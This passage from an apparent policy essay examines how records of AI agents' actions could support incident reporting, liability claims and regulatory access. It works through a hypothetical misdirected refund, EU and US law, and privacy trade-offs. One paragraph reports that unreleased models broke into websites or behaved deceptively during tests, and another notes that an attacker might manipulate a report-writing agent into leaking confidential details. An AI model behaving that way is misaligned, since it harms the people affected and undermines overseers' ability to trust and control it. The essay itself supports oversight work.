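| Likely cause | The order lookup returned both accounts without labels | Person, using captured content |
| Other customers affected | 14 similar refunds since version 2.4.0 | Search of traces and orders, checked by a person |
| Correction | Order system now labels accounts; refunds reissued | Person |

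The cause, the 14 refunds and the correction are invented. Software could fill in about a third of the form on its own, mostly the parts that people find tedious and often get wrong, such as exact times and versions. It could also do much of the search for other affected customers. Their number may be the most valuable entry, because 14 misdirected refunds, unlike one, suggest a fault that will continue. The search would need the destination account of every refund, so it would fail if the retailer had left content capture off or kept only one trace in ten.

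People would have to supply nearly all the information that makes the event an incident, including the fact that 7730 was the wrong account. The retailer learned that from the buyer, not from its telemetry.

### Filing reports automatically

A regulator might still want software to detect and report incidents without waiting for someone at the firm, but false alarms make this difficult. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks, 100 of which involve a real incident. A detector that catches 95% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of other tasks would raise 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. An authority that received them all would soon stop reading them, because fewer than one in a hundred would be real.

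A precise rule can do much better. The retailer's software could compare each refund's destination with the account that paid and raise an alert only if they differ. That might catch nearly all of these mistakes with few false alarms, but people often think of such a rule only after the first incident.

Automatic alerts could also discourage firms from improving their detection. Article 73's deadline starts when the firm becomes aware of the incident, and a court might decide that a firm was aware as soon as its software raised an alert, even if nobody read it. A firm with good detection would then have to report sooner than a firm with none.

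Alerts are more promising as a way to preserve evidence. If an alert about a suspicious refund made the retailer's software keep the relevant traces for two more years, a false alarm would only take up some storage and add some privacy risk. A person could later decide whether to report the refund, and the software could fill in the parts of the form that come from the trace.

Incident reports can leak information. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might attack a system subject to reporting duties to force the victim to disclose confidential details. Publishing only totals may not prevent leaks, since someone could file false reports and combine them with the published figures to learn about a competitor's incident. If an agent helps write or analyse the reports, an attacker could also try to make it reveal something the firm meant to leave out.

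They suggest that standardised reports should avoid free text and use broad categories, each with enough cases that no single firm can be identified. That would protect firms, but other retailers couldn't learn from a category such as "wrong tool arguments" that unlabelled accounts were the problem. Ezell and colleagues propose a limited report, with fuller logs available to investigators. This seems better, although a regulator would still have to publish enough detail for other firms to learn from.

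### Under-reporting and the example of aviation

Firms may stay silent because of leaks, but also because they are usually the first to learn of an incident and they decide whether it meets the definition. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage firms even from documenting incidents, and that developers have little incentive to share their findings. For general-purpose models, the Commission has tried to reassure companies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may help a little, but customers or journalists can still draw their own conclusions.

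Aviation suggests that mandatory reporting can work without making people afraid to report. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report events that could pose a significant safety risk, whether or not anyone was hurt, and adds a voluntary scheme for everything else. Authorities remove names from the reports. The regulation limits how employers and governments can punish people for honest mistakes they report, but it does not protect deliberate misconduct or gross negligence. Pustozerova and colleagues think a similar approach could support Article 73.

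This answers the fear of punishment well and also addresses the problem of near misses, but it would be harder to apply to agents. Aviation's rules protect individuals who report, often about their own mistakes, whereas Article 73 puts the duty on a firm with customers and a share price to protect. Legislators who wanted to copy aviation would have to give the retailer's engineers a protected way to report the refund themselves. Even then, removing names may not hide the firm if only one company in a country runs that kind of agent.

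Aviation also has far fewer firms to supervise, and their staff are trained to report incidents. Many of the firms that deploy agents will be retailers, clinics and small offices whose staff have never filed a safety report. A voluntary scheme might be the easiest place for them to start, particularly if their software could attach a redacted trace to the form. An engineer who found the unlabelled accounts would then only need to write a few sentences about what went wrong.

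## Whether traces can settle who is liable

Knowing what caused a bad refund isn't enough to decide who should pay for it. A court would have to answer several more questions, and a trace helps much more with some than with others.

| Question | What traces could show about the refund | What the court would need from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | With content capture, that the agent requested €180 for account 7730 | Whether the buyer had agreed to the recipient getting the money |
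| Who controlled it? | Which firm's software ran each step | Contracts, and who could change the instructions, model and tools |
| Was the product defective, or a firm careless? | What the model received, and whether earlier refunds had gone wrong | What checks a careful retailer would have used |
| Did that cause the loss? | The order of the steps | What would have happened without the mistake |

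The buyer hardly needs a trace. The retailer owed the buyer €180, and paying somebody else doesn't normally cancel a debt, so a bank statement showing no refund would usually be enough. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took a similarly simple approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The passenger's evidence included a screenshot of the chat.

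Traces matter more once the retailer has repaid the buyer and wants the money back from its suppliers. Its claim against the payment company is the easier one to settle. If the payment company received a request to pay account 7730 and paid that account, it did its job, because EU payment law generally treats a payment as correct if it reaches the account the payer specified. If the request was to pay account 2214, the payment company is probably at fault. The two firms' records of the request should be enough to decide.

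The claim against the model company is much harder. Suppose the trace shows that the order record labelled both accounts clearly and the model still selected 7730. The model company could reply that everyone knows models make mistakes, that its terms warn customers about them, and that the retailer let the model send payments without checking the destination account. Whether the retailer was careless would depend on how often such mistakes happen and how much a check would have cost. A trace of one refund can't establish that, but a year of traces might, particularly if they showed a dozen earlier refunds to the wrong account that nobody at the retailer had followed up.

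A court would also want to know what the retailer had authorised. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, to AI agents. Kolt finds this law useful for describing problems such as how much discretion an agent has, but doubts that the usual remedies, including monitoring, will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. A more basic difficulty in the refund case is that the retailer may never have decided whom the agent could pay.

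### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to claim compensation for some kinds of harm. Manufacturers must pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the start date from 10 December to 9 December, because the original text left products launched on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one.

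Software, including AI systems used over the internet, now counts as a product. The retailer would be the manufacturer of its agent even if it built it only for its own use. An older agent can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

The misdirected refund still falls outside the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless its use is purely professional, and the loss of private data. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss, which is lost money that doesn't result from one of those harms. Money that a consumer's own agent loses is also excluded. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their bank login will bear the losses.

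Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves either. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an agent couldn't rely on the directive, even though the AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk. The two laws overlap most for physical products that contain AI, and the AI Act's logging duties for those products don't start until August 2028.

A different accident would be covered. Suppose the retailer sells connected coffee machines under its own brand, and its agent can change their settings remotely. A customer complains of weak coffee, the agent raises the pressure too far, and the machine scalds the customer. If the product was defective, the retailer is liable as its manufacturer. If a defect in the model made the product defective, the model company may also be liable as the maker of a component. So may the firm that supplied the tool for changing settings.

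The customer can claim the full amount from any liable firm, and no contract between the firms can reduce that. The firm that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, except from a small software supplier it has agreed not to pursue. As with the refund, a detailed trace may matter more to the firms dividing the cost than to the customer.

### Disclosure, and the temptation to keep less

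To get the retailer's trace, the scalded customer must offer enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a medical report and a copy of the chat. The court must then order the retailer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the retailer to present the evidence in an understandable form. Under the recitals, the retailer may have to compile new documents from its data, so handing over raw spans might not be enough.

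If the retailer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The retailer can try to rebut this. How strongly the rule rewards good records depends on what the retailer did before the customer sued:

| What the retailer did | Likely effect |
| --- | --- |
| Kept the trace and disclosed it | The trace counts as evidence for whichever side it supports |
| Kept the trace and refused to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
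| Never recorded the pressure setting | The retailer has nothing to disclose, so this presumption probably doesn't apply |
| Deleted the trace on schedule before any complaint | Probably the same, unless national law penalises the deletion |
| Sold a system that couldn't keep logs required by law | The court presumes a defect, if the requirement was meant to prevent that kind of harm |

The third and fourth rows are the problem, because a retailer that expects its traces to count against it could leave content capture off and delete everything after a few weeks. The last row partly addresses this, but it comes from a recital about products without "the means to log information", so an agent that can keep logs seems to pass even if its owner keeps only one trace in a hundred. The row will also have little effect on AI systems before the AI Act's logging duties start.

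Another presumption helps the customer more. If a defect is excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes one as long as the customer shows that a defect is likely. Under the recitals, the customer needn't explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. A missing log would make the difficulty easier to argue. If the malfunction is obvious, as when a bottle explodes in normal use, the customer may not need a log.

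Retailers also have selfish reasons to keep records. A good trace might show that the customer raised the pressure by hand, which could reduce what the retailer owes, or that the fault was in a supplier's tool. So the directive probably encourages firms that trust their agents to log well and discourages firms that don't, which is roughly the opposite of what a regulator would want.

Retention periods make this worse. A customer has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right normally expires ten years after the product's launch, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months, though Mahale points out that providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. A court in 2032 might have a full description of how the agent was supposed to work but no record of what it did. A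 presumption against firms that fail to keep a few specified records would address this more directly than a presumption against firms that refuse to hand them over.

The directive's disclosure rules also apply only to the parties to the case. If the customer sues the retailer alone, national law determines whether the court can order the model company to produce its copy of the conversation.

### National laws and the directive that never passed

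EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will probably be late. An August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Where a country is late, claimants generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

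The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and that some countries are writing new disclosure rules while others rely partly on existing ones. The same missing trace could therefore hurt a retailer more in Finland than in Germany.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped with some of the harms that the first proposal leaves out. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if a firm refused, which could have helped the rejected job applicant. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally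 withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

Some politicians want the withdrawn liability proposal back, but a revival doesn't look close. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

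### A right to an explanation

The rejected applicant's one other way to get information is through Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. As Mahale notes, this right began to apply about sixteen months before the logging duties will, so for now an employer may owe an explanation even though it did not have to keep any record of how the agent ranked the applicant.

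The right also applies only against the deployer, in this case the employer. The company that built the agent, and understands it best, owes nothing under this article. The employer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision but, as Mahale reads it, not how the system produced its output. An employer could perhaps comply by writing that the agent ranked applicants, a manager interviewed the top ten, and this applicant came fortieth for lack of experience. That might help the applicant decide whether to sue, but it wouldn't show whether the ranking was fair.

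### What car recorders got right

Cars are the best precedent for a standard record that courts can use. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves data from the moments around a crash. US rules don't require a recorder, but since September 2012 any that a manufacturer installs in most light vehicles must save at least 15 items, including speed, braking, throttle position and whether the driver wore a seat belt. The rules also set a range and accuracy for many of these items and require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available.

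The original rule for event data recorders in cars required five seconds of data from before the crash, with two readings a second. Five seconds often wasn't enough to include what the driver first did to avoid the crash. In December 2024, nearly two decades after the first rule, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) raised the requirement to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, with September 2027 as the main compliance date. A regulator choosing which fields agents must record should expect to get some of them wrong too.

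Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else can access it only with consent, with a court's authorisation or under one of a few exceptions, such as for a federal safety investigation. The Georgia Supreme Court held in *Mobley v. State* (2019) that police should have obtained a warrant before downloading a driver's data after a fatal crash.

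Courts have used the data against drivers and in favour of manufacturers. In *Matos v. State* (2005), a Florida appeal court upheld the use of data from a recorder that had logged 114 mph in a 30 mph zone. In *Bachman v. General Motors* (2002), an Illinois driver claimed her airbag had gone off without a crash and made her lose control. General Motors relied on data from the same module that controlled the airbag. She argued that a faulty module couldn't be trusted to record its own fault, but the court admitted the data and General Motors won. A retailer that defends its agent with the agent's own trace would be in much the same position as General Motors.

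The comparison is weaker in two ways. An expert can check a recorded speed against skid marks and damage, but has no such check for a "reason for refund" field. A driver also owns the car's data, while the buyer of the coffee machine has no similar claim to the retailer's trace.

### The Horizon convictions

British courts trusted computer records far too much. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran local branches, on evidence from its accounting system, Horizon, that money was missing. Other authorities brought more cases, and by the usual count courts convicted over 900 people. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change a branch's accounts without the knowledge of the person running it.

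Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that computers work unless there is evidence that they don't. Defendants in the Post Office cases therefore had to find faults in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could inspect. More detailed audit data often existed, but the Post Office frequently failed to obtain or disclose it, so better logging alone wouldn't have saved the defendants. Those failures were central to the Court of Appeal's reasoning when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021.

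Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024 but left the evidential presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption in criminal cases from January to April 2025. It distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device captures, such as a text message. An agent's trace contains both kinds, because it captures the customer's complaint and also includes the status on a span, which the software generates to record what it did.

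The presumption would be particularly misleading for agents. In the refund example, every operation finished without an error, so the computer did work properly in the ordinary sense. A judge could correctly presume this and still not know whether the money went to the right person.

### How ChatGPT logs reached court

The largest dispute over AI conversation records so far arose in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. Some business customers were exempt. OpenAI no longer had to save new chats after that September, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

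The next dispute was about how many logs OpenAI should produce. News organisations had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and produce only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Chats that didn't reproduce any journalism could still matter because they bore on OpenAI's fair-use defence.

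The case shows that firms using agents may have to suspend their deletion schedules as soon as someone sues, and that a court may want records of millions of ordinary tasks to compare with the disputed ones. This gives firms another reason to keep fewer records from the start, and US federal rules do little to discourage that. They penalise the loss of electronic records only if a party should have been preserving them for a lawsuit, and reserve the harshest penalties for parties that meant to deprive the other side of them.

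### Who gains from a common format

Supporters of a common format argue that it would make disputes cheaper. The retailer, the model company and the payment company might otherwise each need an expert to explain their own logs. With a common format, a single expert could build a timeline from all three, and the retailer would spend little to comply with an order to present evidence understandably. Car recorders support this argument, since investigators can read those from many makes with the same equipment.

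A common format may save less than supporters hope. The ChatGPT dispute was mostly about how many conversations to produce and how to protect users' privacy, and a better format wouldn't have settled either question. It would probably help most in small disputes between firms, where €180 or even €18,000 doesn't justify hiring three experts.

Comparable records could also help insurers. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, a sign that some insurers find the risk hard to price. The records would show an insurer which agents can make payments, up to what amount and with what checks. The insurer would still have to match the records with claims, because a trace doesn't show whether a refund was a loss. Even before a standard exists, an insurer could refuse to cover the retailer's agent unless the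 retailer kept the content of every payment request.

The main objection is that whoever designs the log can influence the verdict. Suppose the retailer records the model's request for 7730 in full but leaves out the retailer's instructions to refund whoever received the goods. The trace would be accurate, but the model company would look responsible. A common format limits how much any one firm can choose what to record, but it gives that choice to the people who write the format. Many of the people who write OpenTelemetry's format work for companies that sell monitoring or AI services. NHTSA avoided this problem by choosing the fields itself.

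The objection is therefore much stronger against logs that firms design for themselves than against minimum logging requirements set by a regulator. Fair requirements would probably have each firm record what it received and what it passed on, so that one firm's record of a handover could be checked against the other's. For the refund, the firms would log the instructions and order record sent to the model, the model's reply, the request that reached the payment company, and the account that company paid.

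## How regulators could get access to the records

A court can order the retailer to disclose a trace only after somebody sues, and few people would sue over €180. An authority could ask about the refund without waiting for a lawsuit, or search for customers who never noticed that theirs went missing. There are roughly four ways it could get the records:

| Arrangement | What the regulator learns | What the standard must fix | Cost | Main abuse |
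| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs handed over on request | Full detail of particular cases | Export format, identifiers, how long firms keep records | Low until a request arrives | The firm leaves out awkward records, or the authority asks for far more than it needs |
| Standard query interface at the firm | Answers to precise questions about all of one firm's records | Exact meaning of each field, query language, who may log in | Every firm has to build and secure an interface | Officials browse without a reason, or an intruder gets in the same way |
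| Aggregate statistics sent regularly | Trends across many firms | Definition of each count, reporting period | Modest but permanent | Firms define failures narrowly, or competitors learn from the figures |
| Continuous feed to a central store | Every reported action at every firm | All of the above, plus identifiers that work across firms and a way to correct errors | Highest, for firms and government | Surveillance of people nobody suspects, or one breach that exposes everybody |

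The order is based on how much an authority can see before it has a reason to look. If it were based on how much detail an authority gets about any one customer, the statistics would come first.

US stock market regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), have requested records from brokers for decades. Brokers once filled in questionnaires on blue paper, but a universal electronic format replaced these in the late 1980s, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Brokers now answer requests by sending the price, date, account and other fields in the shared format. Separate SEC rules set out which records they must keep and how they store them. A similar approach would suit agents, since the retailer could use any monitoring tool that can export a standard trace. But the authority would need to know which firm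 to ask, and the firm would prepare the answer.

With a query interface, the authority could ask the retailer's system for every October refund that went to an account other than the one that paid. The customers' messages would stay at the retailer. A query interface needs a tighter standard than a request does, because nobody at the firm interprets the question. If the retailer never recorded destination accounts, the query might return zero, which would look as if no such refunds had been made. Denmark has a similar arrangement for online gambling. Licensed operators store standardised records of bets on a server that the regulator can read remotely, and a separate system lets the regulator detect later changes to those records.

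*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests that governments ask AI companies for aggregate statistics, such as usage by industry, the purpose of requests and how much applications use tools. It cites the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. Voluntary figures would come mostly from companies on good terms with the government, so a legislature might have to make reporting compulsory. Statistics are also rarely enough to settle a case. The SEC gets daily totals of trades from clearing houses, and says they are typically only a starting point for deciding whom to contact. Reported figures can also miss mistakes, because a retailer that never checked its refunds could honestly report that it knew of none.

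### What EU authorities can already demand

Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give a national authority access to any automatically generated logs they control, if the authority makes a reasoned request. It is in one of the postponed sections, so it doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

Article 74 places AI systems under the EU's general law on product surveillance, which lets authorities demand relevant data from firms in any format and inspect premises without warning. For high-risk systems, the article also gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to develop the system, including remote access through a programming interface. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The remote-access provision doesn't mention logs from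 a system in use, so it isn't a clear basis for a query interface to an agent's traces.

An authority can use these powers only to check duties that the firm has. For the refund agent, the main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. An authority could therefore probably ask for evidence of that notice, but it would struggle to justify asking for the payment span.

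The AI Office's powers have grown since July 2026. According to Orrick, the amendments set out what the office must state when it requests information, whether by a simple request or a formal decision, and clarify its powers to inspect firms remotely and on site. The office can also recover its costs from a firm once it establishes a breach, which should make a long investigation easier to afford. These powers are for investigating particular firms and don't create a permanent feed of records. They also don't prescribe a log format, so an inspector would usually get whatever format the firm already uses.

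### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

American agencies can get records without any law specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices by sending a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena it can use before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

In October 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas followed a series of incidents involving models the companies hadn't yet released, some of which had broken into websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during tests. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand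 ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

After seeking documents, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received demands too, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

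Regulators can use subpoenas to request many kinds of records. If an American retailer advertised that its agent sends refunds only to the buyer, the FTC could request the traces, the refund policy and the emails in which staff discussed complaints, because a false claim might be deceptive. A trace standard would help only with the traces. But a 50-page demand takes time to write and longer to answer, so an agency can't send one to every firm that runs an agent. The agency also has to suspect something before it sends one. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-leads, tried to address this need for prior suspicion in early October by announcing that AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix them.

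### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The best evidence on storing records centrally comes from the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. It was created partly in response to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, according to the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court. Share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes, but regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account. They had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers, which is slow and error-prone when the records don't share identifiers.

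The SEC proposed a single database the same month. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024. Exchanges and brokers now report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The system links their separate identifiers for each order into one history, much as trace identifiers link spans from different firms.

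The audit trail includes cancelled orders, so investigators can now use it to detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead other traders. The older request system covers only completed trades. Regulators can also now search for patterns across firms before they have a suspect. SEC staff used the database to uncover an alleged scheme in which an employee of a large investor tipped off an outside trader about upcoming trades. The trader allegedly bought or sold first and made more than $47 million.

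Similar cases could arise with agents. If pricing agents at three competing retailers learned to raise prices together, each retailer's traces might look normal, and an authority would have to compare all three.

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. The plan had anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If those counts are comparable, each record cost less than half as much as expected, and the overrun came from the tenfold increase in volume. The budget fell to about $156 million for 2026, after the SEC relaxed rules on processing and storage.

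Personal data caused a longer dispute. The original plan would have collected customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The SEC dropped Social Security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and Americans' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete customer information already in the system. An investigator now sees one code for each customer, which is the same across brokers, and has to ask a broker for the name.

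In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, SEC commissioner Peirce (2026) argues that these changes don't answer the main objection, which is that the government monitors every investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing. An official could still work around the safeguards to pursue a personal or political enemy, and the government that collects the data also decides what counts as wrongdoing. Peirce concedes that most users would never abuse the data, but thinks limits on government must account for the few who might.

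Brokers and exchanges have also fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's 2023 funding arrangement as arbitrary and capricious but left the database running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026, and a brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that one too. The *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports their case.

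In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, and to fund it with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and comments are open until 25 January 2027. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the securities industry's trade group supports the change. Brokers had complained for years that they helped pay for the database but had no vote on its budget. The proposal may fix that, but it wouldn't meet Peirce's objection, since the government would own the whole database.

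The central store for share trading took 14 years to finish after the crash, even though share trading should be an easy case. The firms are already licensed, the SEC has clear authority over most of them, and a few kinds of event cover nearly everything. Agents do far more varied things at firms that no single authority supervises, so a general store of their traces would probably be slower and more expensive to build. A store limited to one narrow activity, such as agents that trade shares, looks more realistic.

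### What traces reveal about people

A record of a share trade is mostly numbers, but an agent's trace with content capture on can contain the user's messages, the files the agent opened and the pages it visited. If someone asks a personal agent to find a clinic and rearrange the week's meetings around the appointment, the trace might include the symptoms, the employer's calendar and emails from colleagues who don't know the agent exists. It could also show what the user considered and rejected.

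Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that as agents take over more of what people do, information about agents may also be information about their users. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because the company that runs an agent sees all its inputs and outputs. A government that wanted to know what someone had been doing could go to one company instead of watching the person directly.

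The store would also be a target for theft. The latest Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool parameters, outputs and reasoning. It also cites a Google framework that treats such logs as attack targets needing their own protection.

EU law restricts what personal data authorities can collect. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone handling personal data, including an authority, may use only what is necessary for a specified purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The GDPR's recitals say that official requests should be reasoned and occasional and shouldn't cover an entire filing system. In *SS SIA* (2022), Latvia's tax office asked a classified-ads website for details of car adverts, including a monthly supply with no end date. The EU's Court of Justice held that a tax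 office may demand such data, but only what a specific purpose requires, and for no longer than strictly necessary.

A permanent feed of customers' conversations would have trouble meeting that standard, and even a special law might not be enough to permit one. In 2014 the same court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, even though the records did not include what people said.

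Some of the data won't exist. Model companies increasingly offer business customers contracts under which they don't log inputs or outputs, as Chan and colleagues describe, though Google kept logs for 72 hours under one of its contracts for practical reasons. If the retailer had a contract like this, the model company would have no independent copy of the text behind the choice of account 7730. Legislators could override these contracts, but the model company would then have to store the conversations it had agreed not to keep.

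Firms also have secrets to protect. The retailer's instructions to its agent might state the amount below which it refunds customers without asking for a photo, which would help fraudsters. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, but a firm may still worry about leaks. Stein and colleagues note that even usage totals by industry or region could show competitors where to expand, although they think publishing a limited amount might help competition.

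### Who would gain power

Some people will run agents on rented computers without going through an agent company. One way to reach those agents is to make cloud companies monitor their customers. Chan and colleagues also worry that this would come close to monitoring much of society, because a handful of companies dominate the cloud market.

Another way to get access to the records is to have tool suppliers refuse agents that don't meet visibility requirements. Suppose payment companies accepted requests only from agents run by certified companies. Users would have little choice but to switch to certified companies, even if those companies logged far too much or offered no agent that worked in the user's language. A rule meant to hold powerful AI companies to account could protect them from smaller rivals.

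This objection seems strong against blanket requirements and weaker against narrow ones. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, free software that lets anyone meet them, and a focus on high-risk tools and business users. They also suggest that courts could consider compliance when deciding liability, as an alternative to tool suppliers shutting out everyone who doesn't comply. They present their measures as options that need more research and don't argue for adopting them immediately.

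### Ways to limit access

Most replies to the privacy objection let an authority see less, or see it later. Chan and colleagues propose varying both the detail in the records and the number of records an authority can reach. For the refunds, that might work as follows:

| Level of detail | What the authority would see | What it would need first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregated | 14 refunds since version 2.4.0 went to an account that hadn't paid | Nothing; the retailer sends the figure monthly |
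| De-identified | The steps of those 14 refunds, with codes in place of names and account numbers | An approved query |
| Identifiable | The buyer's name, the messages and both account numbers | A compelling reason, checked by an independent adjudicator |

The Consolidated Audit Trail now works similarly, with codes in the central store and names held by the brokers. Its use so far suggests that investigators can do a lot before they need to know who somebody is. But moving names out of the central store doesn't make them safe. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* notes that the older system, which regulators still use to get names, has been criticized for sending Social Security numbers in plaintext.

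Redaction needs similar care. If the retailer blanked out every account number, nobody could see that the money went to the wrong account. Replacing each number with its own code, used throughout the records, would keep the mismatch visible. Free text is harder to redact, because a customer who mentions a rare illness and a small town may be identifiable without a name. If the firm stores the text separately from the spans, as OpenTelemetry already recommends for sensitive systems, an authority could read the steps and ask for the text only if it had questions about them.

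Another option is to give authorities access only after an incident. That would rule out routine surveillance, and it fits the way EU authorities already work. But somebody has to notice the incident, and 14 customers who each lost a refund might never find out about one another. Monthly statistics would partly solve this problem, since a rise in mismatched refunds could give the authority a reason to ask for the records. The retailer would still have to keep everyone's traces in case one of them mattered.

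Under decentralised logging, no single organisation would hold all the records. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data. Bengio and colleagues describe an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of what their agent did, which they could choose to share with an authority. Both ideas would make mass surveillance harder, but the authority would see only the records that people agreed to share, and someone using an agent for fraud would keep theirs private.

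### Whether anyone could read them

Authorities would also need people who understand the records. Stein and colleagues point out that asking for the right data takes expertise, and an authority learns what to request partly by analysing the data it has already received. They suggest that governments hire analysts or pay outside researchers to do the work.

A hypothetical calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day, every task produces a trace like the refund's, and a trained person needs five minutes to read one:

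| Quantity | Calculation | Result per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traces | 1,000 firms × 10,000 tasks | 10 million |
| Spans | 10 million traces × 6 | 60 million |
| Text going into and out of the model | 10 million traces × 2,057 tokens | About 21 billion tokens, or 80 gigabytes |
| People needed to read everything | 10 million traces ÷ 96 per person in eight hours | About 104,000 |

Storing this much data would be easy, since the Consolidated Audit Trail took in roughly 600 billion events per trading day in 2024, about 10,000 times as many. But the refund is a very short task. An agent that spends a day writing software could produce hundreds of times as much text. The SEC's tenfold underestimate is also a reason to distrust early forecasts, including this one.

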